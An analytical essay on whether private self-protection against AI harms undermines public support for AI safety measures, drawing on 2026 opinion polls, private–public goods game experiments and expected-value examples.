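No survey appears to have asked people how much of the harm from a long-run AI risk they could avoid on their own. The closest questions about AI concern everyday use. People answering the questionnaire in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) rate from 0 to 10 how well they can prevent an AI from influencing their everyday decisions. *Examining University Students' Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content (AIGC) Verification Intention* (2026) covers students' confidence that they can check AI-generated material, and predicts that confident students will be more motivated to protect themselves. Such confidence is weak evidence of whether a person could cope with losing their occupation.

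Larger surveys have measured hopes and fears about AI but not how well people expect to cope. *Americans largely think AI will make their personal information less secure* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 71% of US adults held this view in February 2026. Those adults could still differ widely in how much of the damage they thought they could prevent. In an August 2025 survey described by the Foundation for American Innovation, 57% of US workers saw new technology as more of an opportunity than a threat. An optimistic worker may expect to adapt to AI or may expect no disruption.

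The best available evidence comes from the Cabinet Office's *UK Public Survey of Risk Perception, Resilience and Preparedness 2026*, which covered emergencies in general and reached 10,791 adults between February and May. Respondents rated how likely each of 15 hazards was to affect their area within two years and, separately, how much it would affect them personally if it did. AI wasn't one of the hazards, but a cyber attack on critical infrastructure was, and 42% thought one likely or very likely.

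Most respondents (61%) agreed that they were capable of preparing for emergencies in their area, but only 13% felt that their household was largely or totally prepared, and half felt slightly or not at all prepared. If a power cut also stopped their gas and water, 25% thought they could meet their household's basic needs for a day at most, and 12% thought they could last six days or more. Money was the most common obstacle, with 29% saying they didn't have enough to prepare further.

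People also overestimated what they had. When the Cabinet Office showed them a list of supplies that specified at least nine litres of bottled water per person for three days, 37% said they had enough. When it asked how many litres they had, only 4% reported that much. Some may not have read the list carefully, and many had other drinks at home. Even so, most of those who claimed to have three days of bottled water had far less, and people can count bottles much more easily than they can predict how employable they will be in 2040.

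A survey about AI could use the same approach. Researchers could first ask workers how likely AI is to take over most of their tasks within ten years, then ask them to suppose that this had happened and estimate how much of their lost income they would recover, and how. Asking how many months they could live on their current savings would provide a check, as the question about litres did.

### What a shield does to the value of prevention

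Private protection makes a public measure less valuable to a person, but how much less depends on whether they have already paid for the protection. Suppose each of three people has a 10% chance of losing $100,000. A private shield costs $5,000 and would cut the loss by 80%, to $20,000. A public measure would halve everyone's chance of the loss, to 5%. The figures are invented, and the example ignores delay and assumes that people care only about their average costs.

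| | Average cost without the measure | Average cost with the measure | What the measure is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot buy the shield | 10% × $100,000 = $10,000 | 5% × $100,000 = $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Would otherwise buy it | $5,000 + 10% × $20,000 = $7,000 | 5% × $100,000 = $5,000 | $2,000 |
| Already has it | 10% × $20,000 = $2,000 | 5% × $20,000 = $1,000 | $1,000 |

The measure, which halves the danger, saves a person who can't buy the shield $5,000 on average. A person about to buy the shield saves $2,000. Without the measure, they would buy it and face expected costs of $7,000, compared with $10,000 if they went unprotected. With the measure, they don't buy it, because their expected costs are $5,000 without the shield and $6,000 with it ($5,000 + 5% × $20,000). A person who already owns the shield saves only $1,000, because they can't get back the $5,000 they paid for it.

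The shield is worth its $5,000 price only when the chance of the loss is above 6.25%, the point at which 80% of the expected loss equals $5,000. If a weaker measure lowered the chance only from 10% to 7%, the prospective buyer would therefore still buy the shield. The measure would save them $600, which is 3% of the $20,000 loss the shield leaves uncovered, compared with $3,000 for the person who can't afford a shield.

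Buying a shield before a vote can change how a person votes. If the original measure required a tax of $1,500 each, someone still considering a shield would vote for the measure, because it is worth $2,000 to them. After buying the shield, the same person would vote against the measure, even though their beliefs about the danger had not changed.

They may also overestimate the shield. If it removes only 20% of the loss, they still stand to lose $80,000, and halving the chance of that loss is worth $4,000 to them. But they think it is worth only $1,000, so they vote against a tax that would benefit them. People could similarly overestimate a retraining plan if too many others have the same one.

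### Buying safety instead of demanding it

The sociologist Andrew Szasz makes a broader argument of this kind in his book *Shopping Our Way to Safety*. An ordinary quarantine isolates people who may be sick to protect everyone else. In what Szasz calls an "inverted quarantine", people who think their surroundings have become dangerous isolate themselves by buying protection.

Szasz begins with the American panic over nuclear fallout, when people considered building shelters in their gardens, and the movement of families from cities to suburbs. He then discusses bottled water and organic food. In each case, people pay to escape a danger that remains for everyone else. Szasz worries that once they feel safe, they stop pressing the government to remove it. If the danger then grows, more people buy protection, and the pressure for a public remedy weakens further.

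In the shield example, this could happen even if everyone judged their protection correctly. Szasz's argument doesn't require correct judgement, because feeling safe is enough to quieten people whether or not the product works. The argument also depends on who buys protection. If the buyers are the people with the most money and political influence, a public measure loses its most powerful supporters first.

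Max Levchin, a co-founder of PayPal, has a similar complaint about Silicon Valley's survivalists. When acquaintances tell him their plans for the apocalypse, he asks how much they have given to the local homeless shelter. He thinks they should spend their money on relieving the social tensions they fear.

However, the people who buy protection may also be the most active campaigners, because taking the danger seriously leads to both. Altman was preparing for disaster in 2016 while helping to run OpenAI, then a nonprofit whose stated purpose was to keep AI from harming humanity. Sutskever, who wanted the bunker, was also one of the company's leading safety researchers. The British survey suggests that ordinary people also combine the two attitudes. Since 61% felt capable of preparing and 82% gave the government full responsibility or a large amount of it, at least about 43% must have held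 both views, though people who hold the government responsible may not be willing to pay higher taxes.

Such overlaps don't refute Szasz, because people who buy protection might have campaigned even more without it. Suppose half of all worried people would campaign if they couldn't buy protection, but they all buy it and only 40% campaign. Among unworried people, who buy nothing, 5% campaign. A survey would show buyers campaigning eight times as often as everyone else, even though protection had reduced the number of worried campaigners by a fifth. To detect that reduction, researchers would have to compare similar groups that differ only in whether they can buy private protection, which is easier to do in a laboratory than across a whole country.

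## What happens to collective protection when people can buy their own

In laboratory experiments, researchers offer private protection to some groups but not others and see which groups still protect everyone. They use the private–public goods game, in which each member of a small group will lose their remaining money unless they are protected. Members can buy a private solution, which protects only the buyer, or contribute to a public solution, which protects every member once the group has paid enough, including those who gave nothing. The designers of these experiments mostly had climate change, health care and security in mind, and none of the experiments is about AI.

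Gross and De Dreu (2019), in *Individual solutions to shared problems create a modern tragedy of the commons*, explain the game using the example of a village that expects a flood. The villagers can build one dam around the whole village, or each can build a more expensive dam around their own house.

At Leiden University, 160 people played a game in groups of four, with some of the 40 groups in a version that allowed punishment. Each player received 10 points in each of ten rounds, 100 in all, and could keep them or put them into a private pool or the group's public pool. After the last round, players kept their remaining points if the public pool had reached 160 or their own private pool had reached its target. Otherwise they lost everything. If all four contributed a fair share of 40 to the public pool, each kept 60. A player who contributed nothing could keep all 100, but only if the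 other three contributed the 160.

Each group played five times, with the private solution costing 80, 70, 60, 50 or 40 points. When it cost 80, twice a fair share, 80% of players solved the problem together. When it cost 40, 99% solved it alone, which wasted nothing because both routes cost the same. Groups wasted the most at the prices in between, where some members paid into the public pool while others bought their own protection. On average, better coordination would have saved a group 45 points.

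Groups turned to the public solution only when the private one cost 68 points, about 1.7 times the 40-point fair share of the public one. Gross and De Dreu describe this as a saving of more than 70%, but that is a percentage of the fair share. The saving is about 41% of the private price.

Players may have paid so much extra because the private solution was certain to work, while the public one depended on three other people. Suppose a player must choose one route at the start and cares only about average earnings. Going private at price c leaves them with 100 − c. Paying a fair share leaves them with 60 if the group succeeds, which they think has probability π. They should pay the fair share if

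60 × π > 100 − c

| Price of the private solution | Points kept by going private | Chance of group success needed to justify a fair share |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 33% |
| 70 | 30 | 50% |
| 60 | 40 | 67% |
| 50 | 50 | 83% |
| 40 | 60 | 100% |

At a price of 68, the required chance is 53%. Players who gave their group roughly even odds would therefore have switched at about the price where groups did switch, even if they didn't particularly value independence. The real game was more complicated because players could change their plans as they watched the public pool grow. Gross and De Dreu acknowledge that their design can't separate fear of failure or exploitation from a wish to be self-reliant.

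There is some evidence that private buyers weren't simply selfish. After the game, players divided money between themselves and a stranger. Those who were more generous in this task had given slightly more to the public pool, but generosity did not correlate with investment in the private pool. When private protection became cheaper, players who had paid at least a fair share while it was expensive were about as likely to switch to it as those who had paid less.

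In ordinary public goods games, letting players punish each other often increases cooperation. In this game, players could spend one point after each round to take three from someone else. With this option, groups chose the public solution more often but ended up poorer overall. The most generous contributors mainly punished players who bought private protection, and those players punished them in return. Both sides largely ignored the free riders, who still gave more to the public pool than the private buyers did.

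### When some people can afford more protection than others

Everyone in that experiment could afford the private solution. Gross, Veistola and colleagues (2020), in *Self-reliance crowds out group cooperation and increases wealth inequality*, made it harder for some people to afford. In half of their 50 groups, all four members received 90 points a round. In the other half, two members received 120 and two received 60. Each round was a separate problem with its own outcome for each member. The public solution cost 180 points. The private solution was unavailable in one block of ten rounds and cost 75, 65, 55 or 45 points in the others.

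Without a private solution, 78% of groups protected everyone, and the unequal groups did about as well as the equal ones. Cooperation fell steadily as private protection became available and then cheaper. When private protection cost 45, the same as a fair share of the public solution, none of the equal groups cooperated and 93% of their members protected themselves. Among the unequal groups, 26% still reached the public target, and only 55% of members bought private protection. Some richer members were evidently paying for a public solution they didn't need.

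The poorer members couldn't afford the private solution when it cost 75 or 65 points, and at 55 it left them with only 5. Together they had 120 of the 180 points needed for the public solution, whereas the two richer members could have paid for all of it. The poorer members put a larger share of their points into the public pool than anyone else, and also lost everything most often. When the poorer members contributed less, the richer ones tended to withdraw and protect themselves, after which the poorer members contributed more. Gross and colleagues suggest that the richer members were using private protection as a threat.

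In this experiment, richer members who cared less about other people's welfare relied more on private protection and gave less to the public solution, and the poorer members earned less as a result. This doesn't necessarily contradict the 2019 result, because if everyone can afford private protection, a generous person can buy it without leaving others unprotected.

At the end of each block, the groups voted on whether an outsider should make their decisions for them in the last round. About 51% of the poorer members voted for this, compared with 37% of the richer ones, and only 30% of votes passed. Both seem to have judged their interests correctly, since the 61 outsiders favoured public solutions and would have substantially narrowed the wealth gap at the richer members' expense.

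Gross and Böhm (2020), in *Voluntary restrictions on self-reliance increase cooperation and mitigate wealth inequality*, report that groups voted overwhelmingly to abolish private solutions when given the chance. Cooperation then rose and inequality fell, particularly between members who differed in their ability to protect themselves. However, support for a ban weakened as private solutions became cheaper.

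A ban on private protection may have been more popular than an outsider because it left everyone in control of their own contribution. A ban can also benefit people who could afford to protect themselves. In the experiment by Gross, Veistola and colleagues, a player with 90 points would keep 15 after buying private protection for 75, but would keep 45 if everyone shared the cost of the public solution. When private protection costs 45, that player gains nothing from a ban, which fits the weaker support for bans at low prices.

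### The same game in 34 countries

The early experiments took place in the Netherlands. Malthouse, Pilgrim and colleagues (2026), in *The private solution trap in collective action problems across 34 nations*, ran the game with 7,504 students in 1,876 groups. In each group, two rich players started with 120 units each and two poor players started with 80. They had ten rounds to pay for private solutions at 60 units each or a public one at 160, and could each spend at most 20 units a round.

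The table shows what players would keep if everyone chose the same route. The bottom row repeats the earlier calculation and gives the chance of group success at which both routes would leave a player equally well off on average.

| | Rich player | Poor player | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting units | 120 | 80 | 400 |
| Kept if everyone goes private | 60 | 20 | 160 |
| Kept if everyone pays 40% of their wealth to the public solution | 72 | 48 | 240 |
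| Chance of success needed to justify paying | 83% | 42% | |

Public protection is better for both rich and poor players, but rich players gain much less from it and need far more confidence in the group. Rich players can also hedge, because after paying their 48 units to the public pool they have 72 left and can still buy private protection if the others contribute too little. Poor players who pay more than 20 units can no longer afford private protection.

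Players' behavior was consistent with these incentives. Among rich players, 62.1% bought private protection, compared with 32.0% of poor players, and the rich bought it more often in every country. Rich players gave 31.3% of their wealth to the public solution, while poor players gave 39.8%. Before the game, participants on average thought it fair for the rich to give 42.7% and the poor 40.3%, so the poor came close to this standard and the rich fell well short.

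Groups kept about 86 units on average, compared with the 240 available through the public solution and the 160 through private ones. Malthouse and colleagues call this kind of outcome the private solution trap, in which people buy private protection, the cheaper public solution loses support, and the poor are most likely to end up with nothing.

Yet 1,151 groups, or 61%, provided the public solution. In about 80% of these groups, at least one player had also completed a private solution. The averages imply that a group put about 139 units into the public pool and at least 113 into completed private solutions, although 160 units in the public pool would have protected everyone. Much of the trap therefore consisted of funding both kinds of protection. Only 15 groups kept the full 240 units, and 11 kept 160 by relying entirely on private protection.

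The outright failures harmed the poor most. Across all groups, 15.7% of poor players and 6.4% of rich players ended up unprotected. They must all have belonged to the 725 groups that failed to provide the public solution, where about 41% of the poor and 17% of the rich lost everything.

Every group in the experiment could buy private protection, so it can't show how many more would have cooperated without that option. The comparison by Gross, Veistola and colleagues is better evidence that private solutions weaken cooperation. The study by Malthouse and colleagues shows that the pattern of private buying by the rich is widespread.

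Malthouse and colleagues also report that inequality within groups rose in every country. On average, the Gini coefficient, which is zero when everyone has the same amount, rose from 0.10 to 0.71. The size of this increase is hard to interpret. The standard formula gives the starting value of 0.10, but with that formula and no negative wealth, a group of four can reach at most 0.75, and only if one member has everything. An average of 0.71 is surprising because most groups protected all their members.

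Inequality might have risen somewhat even without private solutions. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes a climate game in which players contributed to a common fund and every group avoided the catastrophe. In groups that started unequal, the Gini coefficient still rose from 0.18 to 0.35 because the poorest members gave more than their share.

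### Luck, merit and early contributions

Malthouse and colleagues tested whether people are less willing to share the cost of protection when they feel they have earned their wealth, and found no detectable difference. All players first spent five minutes on addition problems. In some groups the two best performers became rich, in some a lottery decided who did, and in others players knew only that one of these two methods had been used. About 47% of players bought private protection in each version, and the share of groups that provided the public solution ranged from 59.5% to 63.6%.

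Early contributions mattered much more. Each extra unit that a group gave to the public pool in the first round was associated with 11% higher odds of success. If this relationship held for larger differences, the odds would be nearly three times as high with ten extra units, which is half of what one player could give in a round. Each additional conditional cooperator in a group, meaning a player who gave more after others had given more, was associated with 56% higher odds of success.

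These results don't prove that persuading someone to contribute early would keep a group from failing. Malthouse and colleagues didn't assign early contributions at random, and cooperative people probably give more both at the start and later. But early giving could plausibly have its own effect, because it gives players choosing between collective and private protection what they most need, which is reassurance that the group will succeed.

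Students bought private protection less often in countries whose cultures emphasise harmony with the world, and more often where cultures emphasise hierarchy or mastery. Trust and income inequality did not explain who bought it. Malthouse and colleagues had not planned these comparisons, and they warn that students in different countries may have understood the game differently.

### How an uncertain danger would change the game

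In the game, anyone without protection is certain to lose. With AI, people disagree about whether the harm will happen at all, so doing nothing may look like the best choice.

In the 34-country game, a rich player who thinks the loss has probability p keeps 120 × (1 − p) on average by doing nothing and 60 by buying the private solution, so buying it is worthwhile only if p is above 50%. For a poor player, p must be above 75%. If a public solution were sure to succeed and everyone paid 40% of their wealth towards it, it would be worthwhile for both players at any probability above 40%.

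These percentages are high because protection in the game is expensive. A measure costing 1% of someone's wealth would be worthwhile at a much lower risk. But whatever the prices, people should give up the more expensive form of protection first as the danger becomes less likely. Uncertainty about AI might therefore reduce purchases of private protection more than support for public protection, at least among people who trust the public measure to work. It would also leave more people paying for neither.

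### A shield that people believe in but that fails

The private solution in these experiments always works, but many private precautions against AI would not be as reliable, and a person can do very little to protect themselves from a loss of human control.

If players wrongly believed that a useless private solution would protect them, they would have no reason to behave differently than if it worked. The 34-country results can therefore give a rough idea of the damage. If every player had made the same choices but all the private solutions had been worthless, everyone in the 725 groups without a public solution would have lost everything. The proportion of unprotected players would have risen from 15.7% to 39% among the poor, and from 6.4% to 39% among the rich. False confidence would have hurt the rich more, because more of them had relied on private solutions and they had more to lose.

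If the private solution works only half the time, a rich player who buys it keeps 30 units on average instead of 60. Paying for the public solution then makes sense if its chance of success is above 42%, compared with 83% when the private solution is reliable. In the experiment, 61% of groups succeeded, so accurate information about an unreliable private solution could have made the public one the better choice for a rich player with realistic expectations. This is a calculation about incentives, and nobody has tested whether people would respond this way.

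Experience might correct false confidence about harms that occur often. Someone whose stored water runs out during a short power cut can buy more before the next one. In the experiment by Gross, Veistola and colleagues, equal groups cooperated more over successive rounds when private protection was expensive, which suggests they were learning. After a permanent loss of work or of control over AI, people might have no chance to apply what they learned.

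### An unknown target and a long wait

Players knew exactly how much the public solution cost, but nobody knows how much research, regulation or restraint would be enough to prevent an AI catastrophe.

Suppose the public solution in the 34-country game might need 120, 160 or 200 units, each equally likely. If everyone paid 40% of their wealth, the group would raise 160 units and succeed two times in three. A rich player would still do better on average by buying private protection, even if they fully trusted the others to pay, while a poor player would do better with the public solution. To guarantee success, everyone would have to pay half of their wealth, which would leave the rich player with 60 units, no more than private protection would.

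Some safety measures have no such target. A measure that cuts the probability of harm by a fifth is useful even if a larger effort would have cut it by half, so a group that falls short doesn't waste everything it has spent. But no single contribution completes the job. In a group of four, one missing payment can cost everyone their savings, which may be why Gross and De Dreu saw fairly little free-riding. Among millions of people, the temptation to free-ride would be much stronger, even if nobody could buy private protection.

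The games also last about an hour at most, while long-run AI risks may be decades away. The experiment by Egberts and colleagues suggests that slowly accumulating harm can weaken cooperation even when nobody has to wait for payment. A real delay adds another problem if people must fund public protection early but can buy private protection at the last minute.

In the 34-country game, a rich player's share of the public solution is 48 units. If the harm is 20 years away and private protection will still cost 60 units just before the harm arrives, that later cost is equivalent to only about 33 units today at a 3% discount rate, so waiting looks cheaper. For a poor player, the two costs are almost equal, at 32 units for the public solution now and about 33, after discounting, for private protection later. This applies to protection that people can buy quickly, such as supplies, and much less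 to savings or a new career. People who wait also risk finding that private protection is no longer available or doesn't work against much more capable AI.

### Who can leave the group

Private alternatives don't always weaken cooperation. In *An outside individual option increases optimism and facilitates collaboration*, Mori, Hanaki and Kameda (2024) let 191 people choose between joining a group project and taking a smaller but certain reward. The computer formed groups of five from those who joined. Each member started with 10 points and could contribute them or keep them. If enough members contributed (at least two, four or five, depending on the version), everyone in the group received 30 points. People who stayed out received 10 extra points whatever the others did.

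Among those who joined, cooperation was 16 to 22 percentage points higher than when everyone had to take part. When all five had to contribute, a person who cared only about average earnings would not join unless they thought each of the others was more than 90% likely to cooperate. Pessimists took the certain reward, so those who joined were more optimistic. Some people also became more optimistic about others and decided to cooperate.

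Mori and colleagues attribute the difference from the earlier experiments to what happens after someone leaves. In their game, the people who stay out have no further effect on the groups. In Gross and De Dreu's game, the public solution still costs 160 points if two members choose the private solution, so the other two must pay 80 each instead of 40.

Systemic AI harms mostly resemble the fixed-group case. Protecting a power grid doesn't become cheaper because some households own generators. Mori and colleagues' result may apply better to a campaign or research charity, which can recruit committed people and carry on without those who would rather look after themselves. It could also help explain why such an organisation works well internally but struggles to protect the wider public.

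Most governments don't rely on voluntary contributions for public protection. Warren points out in an article for the British Psychological Society that people pay taxes for public services even if they also use private alternatives. A household that stocked up for an AI-driven blackout couldn't deduct the cost from its share of a national grid-protection programme. Private protection would threaten that programme mainly if it changed how people voted. The closest parallel in these experiments is the vote on whether to let an outsider decide what members should pay, which members who could more easily protect themselves were less willing to accept.

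## Whether expected personal harm drives support for safety measures

Most of the richer members judged the outsider by how much they themselves stood to lose. If people judge AI policy the same way, those who expect to escape harm from AI will give safety measures little support, however much they fear for everyone else.

However, around 1980 the political scientists Donald Kinder and Roderick Kiewiet found that Americans' votes followed their view of the national economy more closely than their own finances, a pattern they called sociotropic voting. If people judge AI in the same way, feeling personally safe from it should make little difference to support for safety measures among those who think it will damage the country.

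Sociotropic voters aren't necessarily generous, since they may treat the state of the country as a forecast of what will later happen to them. Voting on principle also means giving up very little expected personal gain. If a measure is worth $2,770 to a voter and a single vote has a one-in-10-million chance of deciding whether it goes ahead, the voter's expected gain from voting for it is about three hundredths of a cent.

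Most people probably fall somewhere between the two accounts. Let w be the weight that a person gives to society's losses, from 0 for pure self-interest to 1 for a purely sociotropic judgement. A safety measure is then worth

D(t) × p × r × [(1 − w) × own loss + w × average loss]

where own loss is e × (1 − s) × L, the loss a person expects to suffer if the harm occurs, and average loss is what they think the average citizen would suffer.

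Someone might put their own exposure at 10% and expect to shield 90% of a $1,000,000 loss, but think the average citizen would lose $250,000. With the delay and probability of the worked case, its safety measure is worth about $110 to them if they think only of themselves and $2,770 if only of society. They would vote for a $1,000 tax if w were above about a third.

Believing that other people are more easily harmed than oneself may even increase support for safety measures. In 1983 W. Phillips Davison described the third-person effect, in which people think the media influence others more than themselves. Later researchers found that people who see a large gap are often more willing to restrict pornography or violent television. AI-made fakes could produce the same reaction. HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds* reports that 56% of respondents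 to the Quinnipiac University poll were confident they could tell real video from AI-generated video. People who trust their own ability to spot fakes but not their neighbours' have a reason to want labels or bans, partly because misled neighbours also vote.

The accounts differ most clearly over two people who are equally afraid for society, only one of whom feels safe.

| Account | Feels safe, fears for society | Fears for both |
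|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | weak support | strong support |
| Sociotropic judgement | strong support | equally strong support |
| Third-person effect | strong support | weaker support |

To test the third-person effect, researchers have to compare people who give the same rating for others' risk but different ratings for their own. Checking whether people who see a larger gap between the two want more restrictions isn't enough. The gap grows whenever someone raises their estimate for others, so it would predict support even if people cared only about society and ignored their own risk.

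### What Americans tell pollsters

In 2026 several pollsters asked Americans whether the government should do more about AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked twice, reporting its spring results in *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) and both sets in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which gives the exact wording. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* covers a Reuters/Ipsos poll, and The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* covers one by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos.

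| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Adults | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg | 17 February–20 March | 1,330 | 65% said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI |
| Quinnipiac | March | 1,397 | 74% said the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI |
| Annenberg | 16 June–19 July | 1,320 | 68% said "too little" |
| Reuters/Ipsos | four days to 20 September | 1,277 | 55% said slowing AI development would be good, 13% bad |
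| ABC/Post/Ipsos | 9–13 October | 2,545 | two-thirds said the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI |

*Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) reports a CBS News and YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, conducted between 16 and 18 September. Most worried that AI models would harm people on their own initiative, and an even larger share worried that people would use the models to harm others. Respondents wanted to slow AI down, but very few wanted to stop it completely. Respondents also doubted that AI companies would manage the technology responsibly by themselves, and more wanted the government to restrict AI development than to promote it.

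Many of these people seem to feel fairly safe themselves. In the CBS poll, workers tended to think AI would reduce the number of jobs, but more of them expected it to make their own job easier than to make it harder. In Quinnipiac's poll, 69% of employed respondents weren't especially worried about losing their job to AI, HotHardware reports. If employed people answered the question about regulation like everyone else, 74% of them wanted more of it. At least 43% (74 + 69 − 100) then both felt safe in their job and wanted more regulation, which is at least 62% of those who felt safe.

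This is hard to explain by self-interest alone, at least where jobs are concerned. Self-interest could still play a part, because the worried workers could be up to 38 points more supportive than the unworried ones. Someone with a secure job may also fear for their privacy, savings or children.

The October poll asked about personal effects in general, and 49% said AI was bad for them personally, while 57% said it was bad for society. If two-thirds wanted more regulation, then at least 18% of respondents (67 − 49) wanted it without thinking AI was bad for them, and at least 10% (67 − 57) wanted it without thinking AI was bad for society. So people can support regulation without holding either belief, just as they can want rules for aircraft and medicines while considering them beneficial.

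### Fear for the country

In Annenberg's spring survey, support for regulating AI varied with the effect people expected AI to have on the United States over the next ten years. The share who said the government had done too little to regulate AI was 83% among those who expected a very negative impact, 57% among those who expected good and bad effects in equal measure, and 43% among those who expected a very positive impact.

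Support for regulation was 40 percentage points higher among the most pessimistic respondents than among the most optimistic, a large gap that the sociotropic account predicts. But the most pessimistic group was only 22% of the sample and accounted for about 18 of the 65 points of overall support, so most of the support came from people with milder views.

The question was about the country, so the 40 points don't measure the effect of expected personal harm. People who fear for the country also tend to fear for themselves, as Brauner and colleagues found in Germany. Some of the 83% may therefore want regulation mainly because they expect to lose their own jobs.

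Annenberg also asked in the spring how worried people were about losing their job or having their hours cut because of AI. It published the answers to this question and support for regulation by age, but it didn't publish support for regulation by level of worry.

| Age | Worried about own job or hours | Expect a negative impact on the US | Say government has done too little |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 29% | 53% | 70% |
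| 30–49 | 44% | 47% | 57% |
| 50–64 | 28% | 36% | 65% |
| 65 and over | 8% | 32% | 73% |

People aged 30–49 were the most worried about their jobs and the least likely to want more regulation. Support was highest among the over-65s, although almost three-quarters of them weren't working and so had no job to lose. This contradicts the simplest self-interest account. It also provides little support for the sociotropic account, since the over-65s were the least pessimistic about the country. In the summer wave, support among the over-65s fell to 70%, below the youngest group's 74%, but the 30–49 group was again the lowest.

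Averages for age groups can mislead, because within each group the worried people may still be the strongest supporters of safety measures. Older people may be more comfortable with regulation of any kind, or benefit less from AI. They also have more to fear from some harms unrelated to work, such as scams.

Answers also differ by party. In the spring, 35% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans were worried about their jobs, and 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little. Worry and support rise together, but party loyalty could produce both. Democrats asked in 2026 whether the government has done enough are partly judging a Republican president.

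### One study in seven countries

The most detailed evidence comes from Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. They surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US in December 2025. The survey used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between invented proposals whose features vary at random. Each respondent judged nine pairs of proposals about AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. Each proposal aimed to strengthen either people's safety against AI harms or innovation in AI, came from either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally.

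A safety objective made people about 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal, roughly four times the effect of either of the other two features. Both proposals had the same objective in about 43% of pairs, which makes the measured effect smaller. When the objectives differed, people must have chosen the safer proposal about 60% of the time.

Six in ten is a clear but not overwhelming majority. Respondents also chose the first of the two proposals on the screen 55.8% of the time, so position mattered a little over half as much as the choice between safety and innovation. The preference for safety was strongest in the UK, Germany and the US, and in China it could have been due to chance.

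Lundgren and Tallberg asked people whether they thought AI was a risk or an opportunity for human society. They also asked, separately for work, policing and war, whether people expected AI to affect them personally in a positive or negative way. People who saw a risk to society preferred safety more strongly, and so did people who expected AI to affect them negatively. The personal result held in all three domains.

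The analysis therefore gives some support to both accounts, but it can't show which is right. Lundgren and Tallberg divided respondents by one belief at a time, so the people who expected personal harm probably also included many who feared for society. To separate the effects of the two beliefs, they would have to compare people who feared equally for society but expected different amounts of personal harm.

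Such comparisons are difficult because some combinations of beliefs are rare. In the Clearer Thinking survey, only 2.4% of participants were more concerned about themselves than about society. At that rate, a typical poll of 1,300 people would include about 31 of them, far too few for a reliable estimate. A sample of 14,239 would include about 340, which might be enough.

Occupation made no significant difference to whether people thought AI required regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg take this as a sign that all kinds of workers share the worry about jobs. But their four broad occupational categories are a poor measure of exposure to AI. For example, translators and surgeons both count as professionals, though translators have much more reason to worry.

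Support for regulating AI rose with income and education. But in an exploratory comparison by Lundgren and Tallberg, the preference for safety over innovation was 8.5 points weaker among people with high education, high income and a professional or managerial job than among people with none of these. They might expect to profit from innovation or to protect themselves from its side effects, or they might expect it to benefit everybody. The comparison doesn't show which explanation is right.

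Observational studies have suggested that workers whose jobs are at risk from automation are more supportive of redistribution. In three experiments reported in *No Rage Against the Machines* (2022), Baobao Zhang told American workers about the effects of automation. The workers became more convinced that it threatened American jobs but didn't change their views on welfare, immigration or trade. Those policies would mostly help people after they had lost work, so the result may not carry over to rules that would prevent the loss.

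Political beliefs may matter more than either kind of fear, although the evidence conflicts. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, used a statistical network to map which answers depended on which others in a German telephone survey of 1,506 people from June 2023. Support for legal requirements depended strongly on political alignment and on whether people thought the existing policy was adequate. The second result is close to a restatement, since people who think the European rules aren't strict enough will naturally want legal requirements. In Lundgren and Tallberg's study, left–right ideology made no difference to general support for regulation. They measured ideology through views on inequality, public ownership and the role of government, while the German study used voting intention. The results may differ because voters follow their party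 on AI without having a consistent ideology.

### Data centres near home and far away

Opposition to data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI systems, offers another way to compare personal and social concerns. The Pulse of NH reports that in the October poll, 66% of Americans opposed new data centres in the country and 72% opposed one in their own community. Most opponents evidently object to data centres anywhere, since opposition was only 6 percentage points higher for one nearby.

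Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) reports that only 8% of opponents in another poll knew of a data centre near their home. Supporters' answers are needed to judge whether this is evidence against self-interest, because few people of any opinion may live near one. Opponents who live far from any data centre may also expect to pay for them through their electricity bills. In Annenberg's spring survey, 38% thought AI would have a negative effect on household utility costs and 14% a positive one.

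Opposition to local data centres can also grow without much change in people's wider views of AI. According to Annenberg's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply* (2026), the share of Americans who opposed new data centres in their area rose from 49% to 61% in about four months. The share who expected AI to harm the country stayed about the same, as did the share who wanted more regulation.

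Not all of this is support for AI safety. CBS News found in September that people worried about jobs and harm from AI models, but its earlier polling had linked scepticism about local data centres to concerns about the environment and resources. A town that rejects a data centre may protect its water supply without making any AI system safer, because the company can build elsewhere.

### Ranking, paying and voting

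People give up nothing by telling a pollster that the government should do more, so a poll can show support for a safety measure that the same people would vote against if they had to pay for it. For example, the five people in the earlier table who would each pay about $550 for a safety measure would all approve of it if it were free, but vote against it if it cost them $1,000 each.

Ranking issues involves a small trade-off, because putting AI first means putting something else lower. For *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), conducted for the advocacy group America Is All In, Blue Rose Research surveyed Americans in March using maxdiff, a method in which people see a few issues at a time and pick the most and least important. AI ranked 30th out of 40 issues, although it was rising faster than any other. In a national Marquette Law School poll, 35% put inflation and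 the cost of living first and 15% put the national economy first, even though respondents also thought AI would be bad for society.

People rank AI much higher when asked what they fear. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* describes the 2026 edition of Chapman University's annual survey of American fears, conducted in the spring. Fear that AI would harm the political process ranked third, behind corrupt government officials and another world war, and fear that it would hurt the economy ranked seventh. AI replacing people at work ranked lower, but still in the top 25. Fears for shared institutions thus ranked above a fear closer to everyday life, as the sociotropic account would predict. However, fearing that machines will replace people isn't quite the same as fearing for one's own job.

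Differences between the questions could explain much of the gap between third and thirtieth. Chapman divided AI into several fears, while Blue Rose Research treated it as one issue among 40. Blue Rose Research also asked about the most important issue "facing America today". A person who expects AI to cause a catastrophe in 2045 could reasonably put the price of food first, so a low ranking may reflect how far off people think the harm is rather than a lack of concern.

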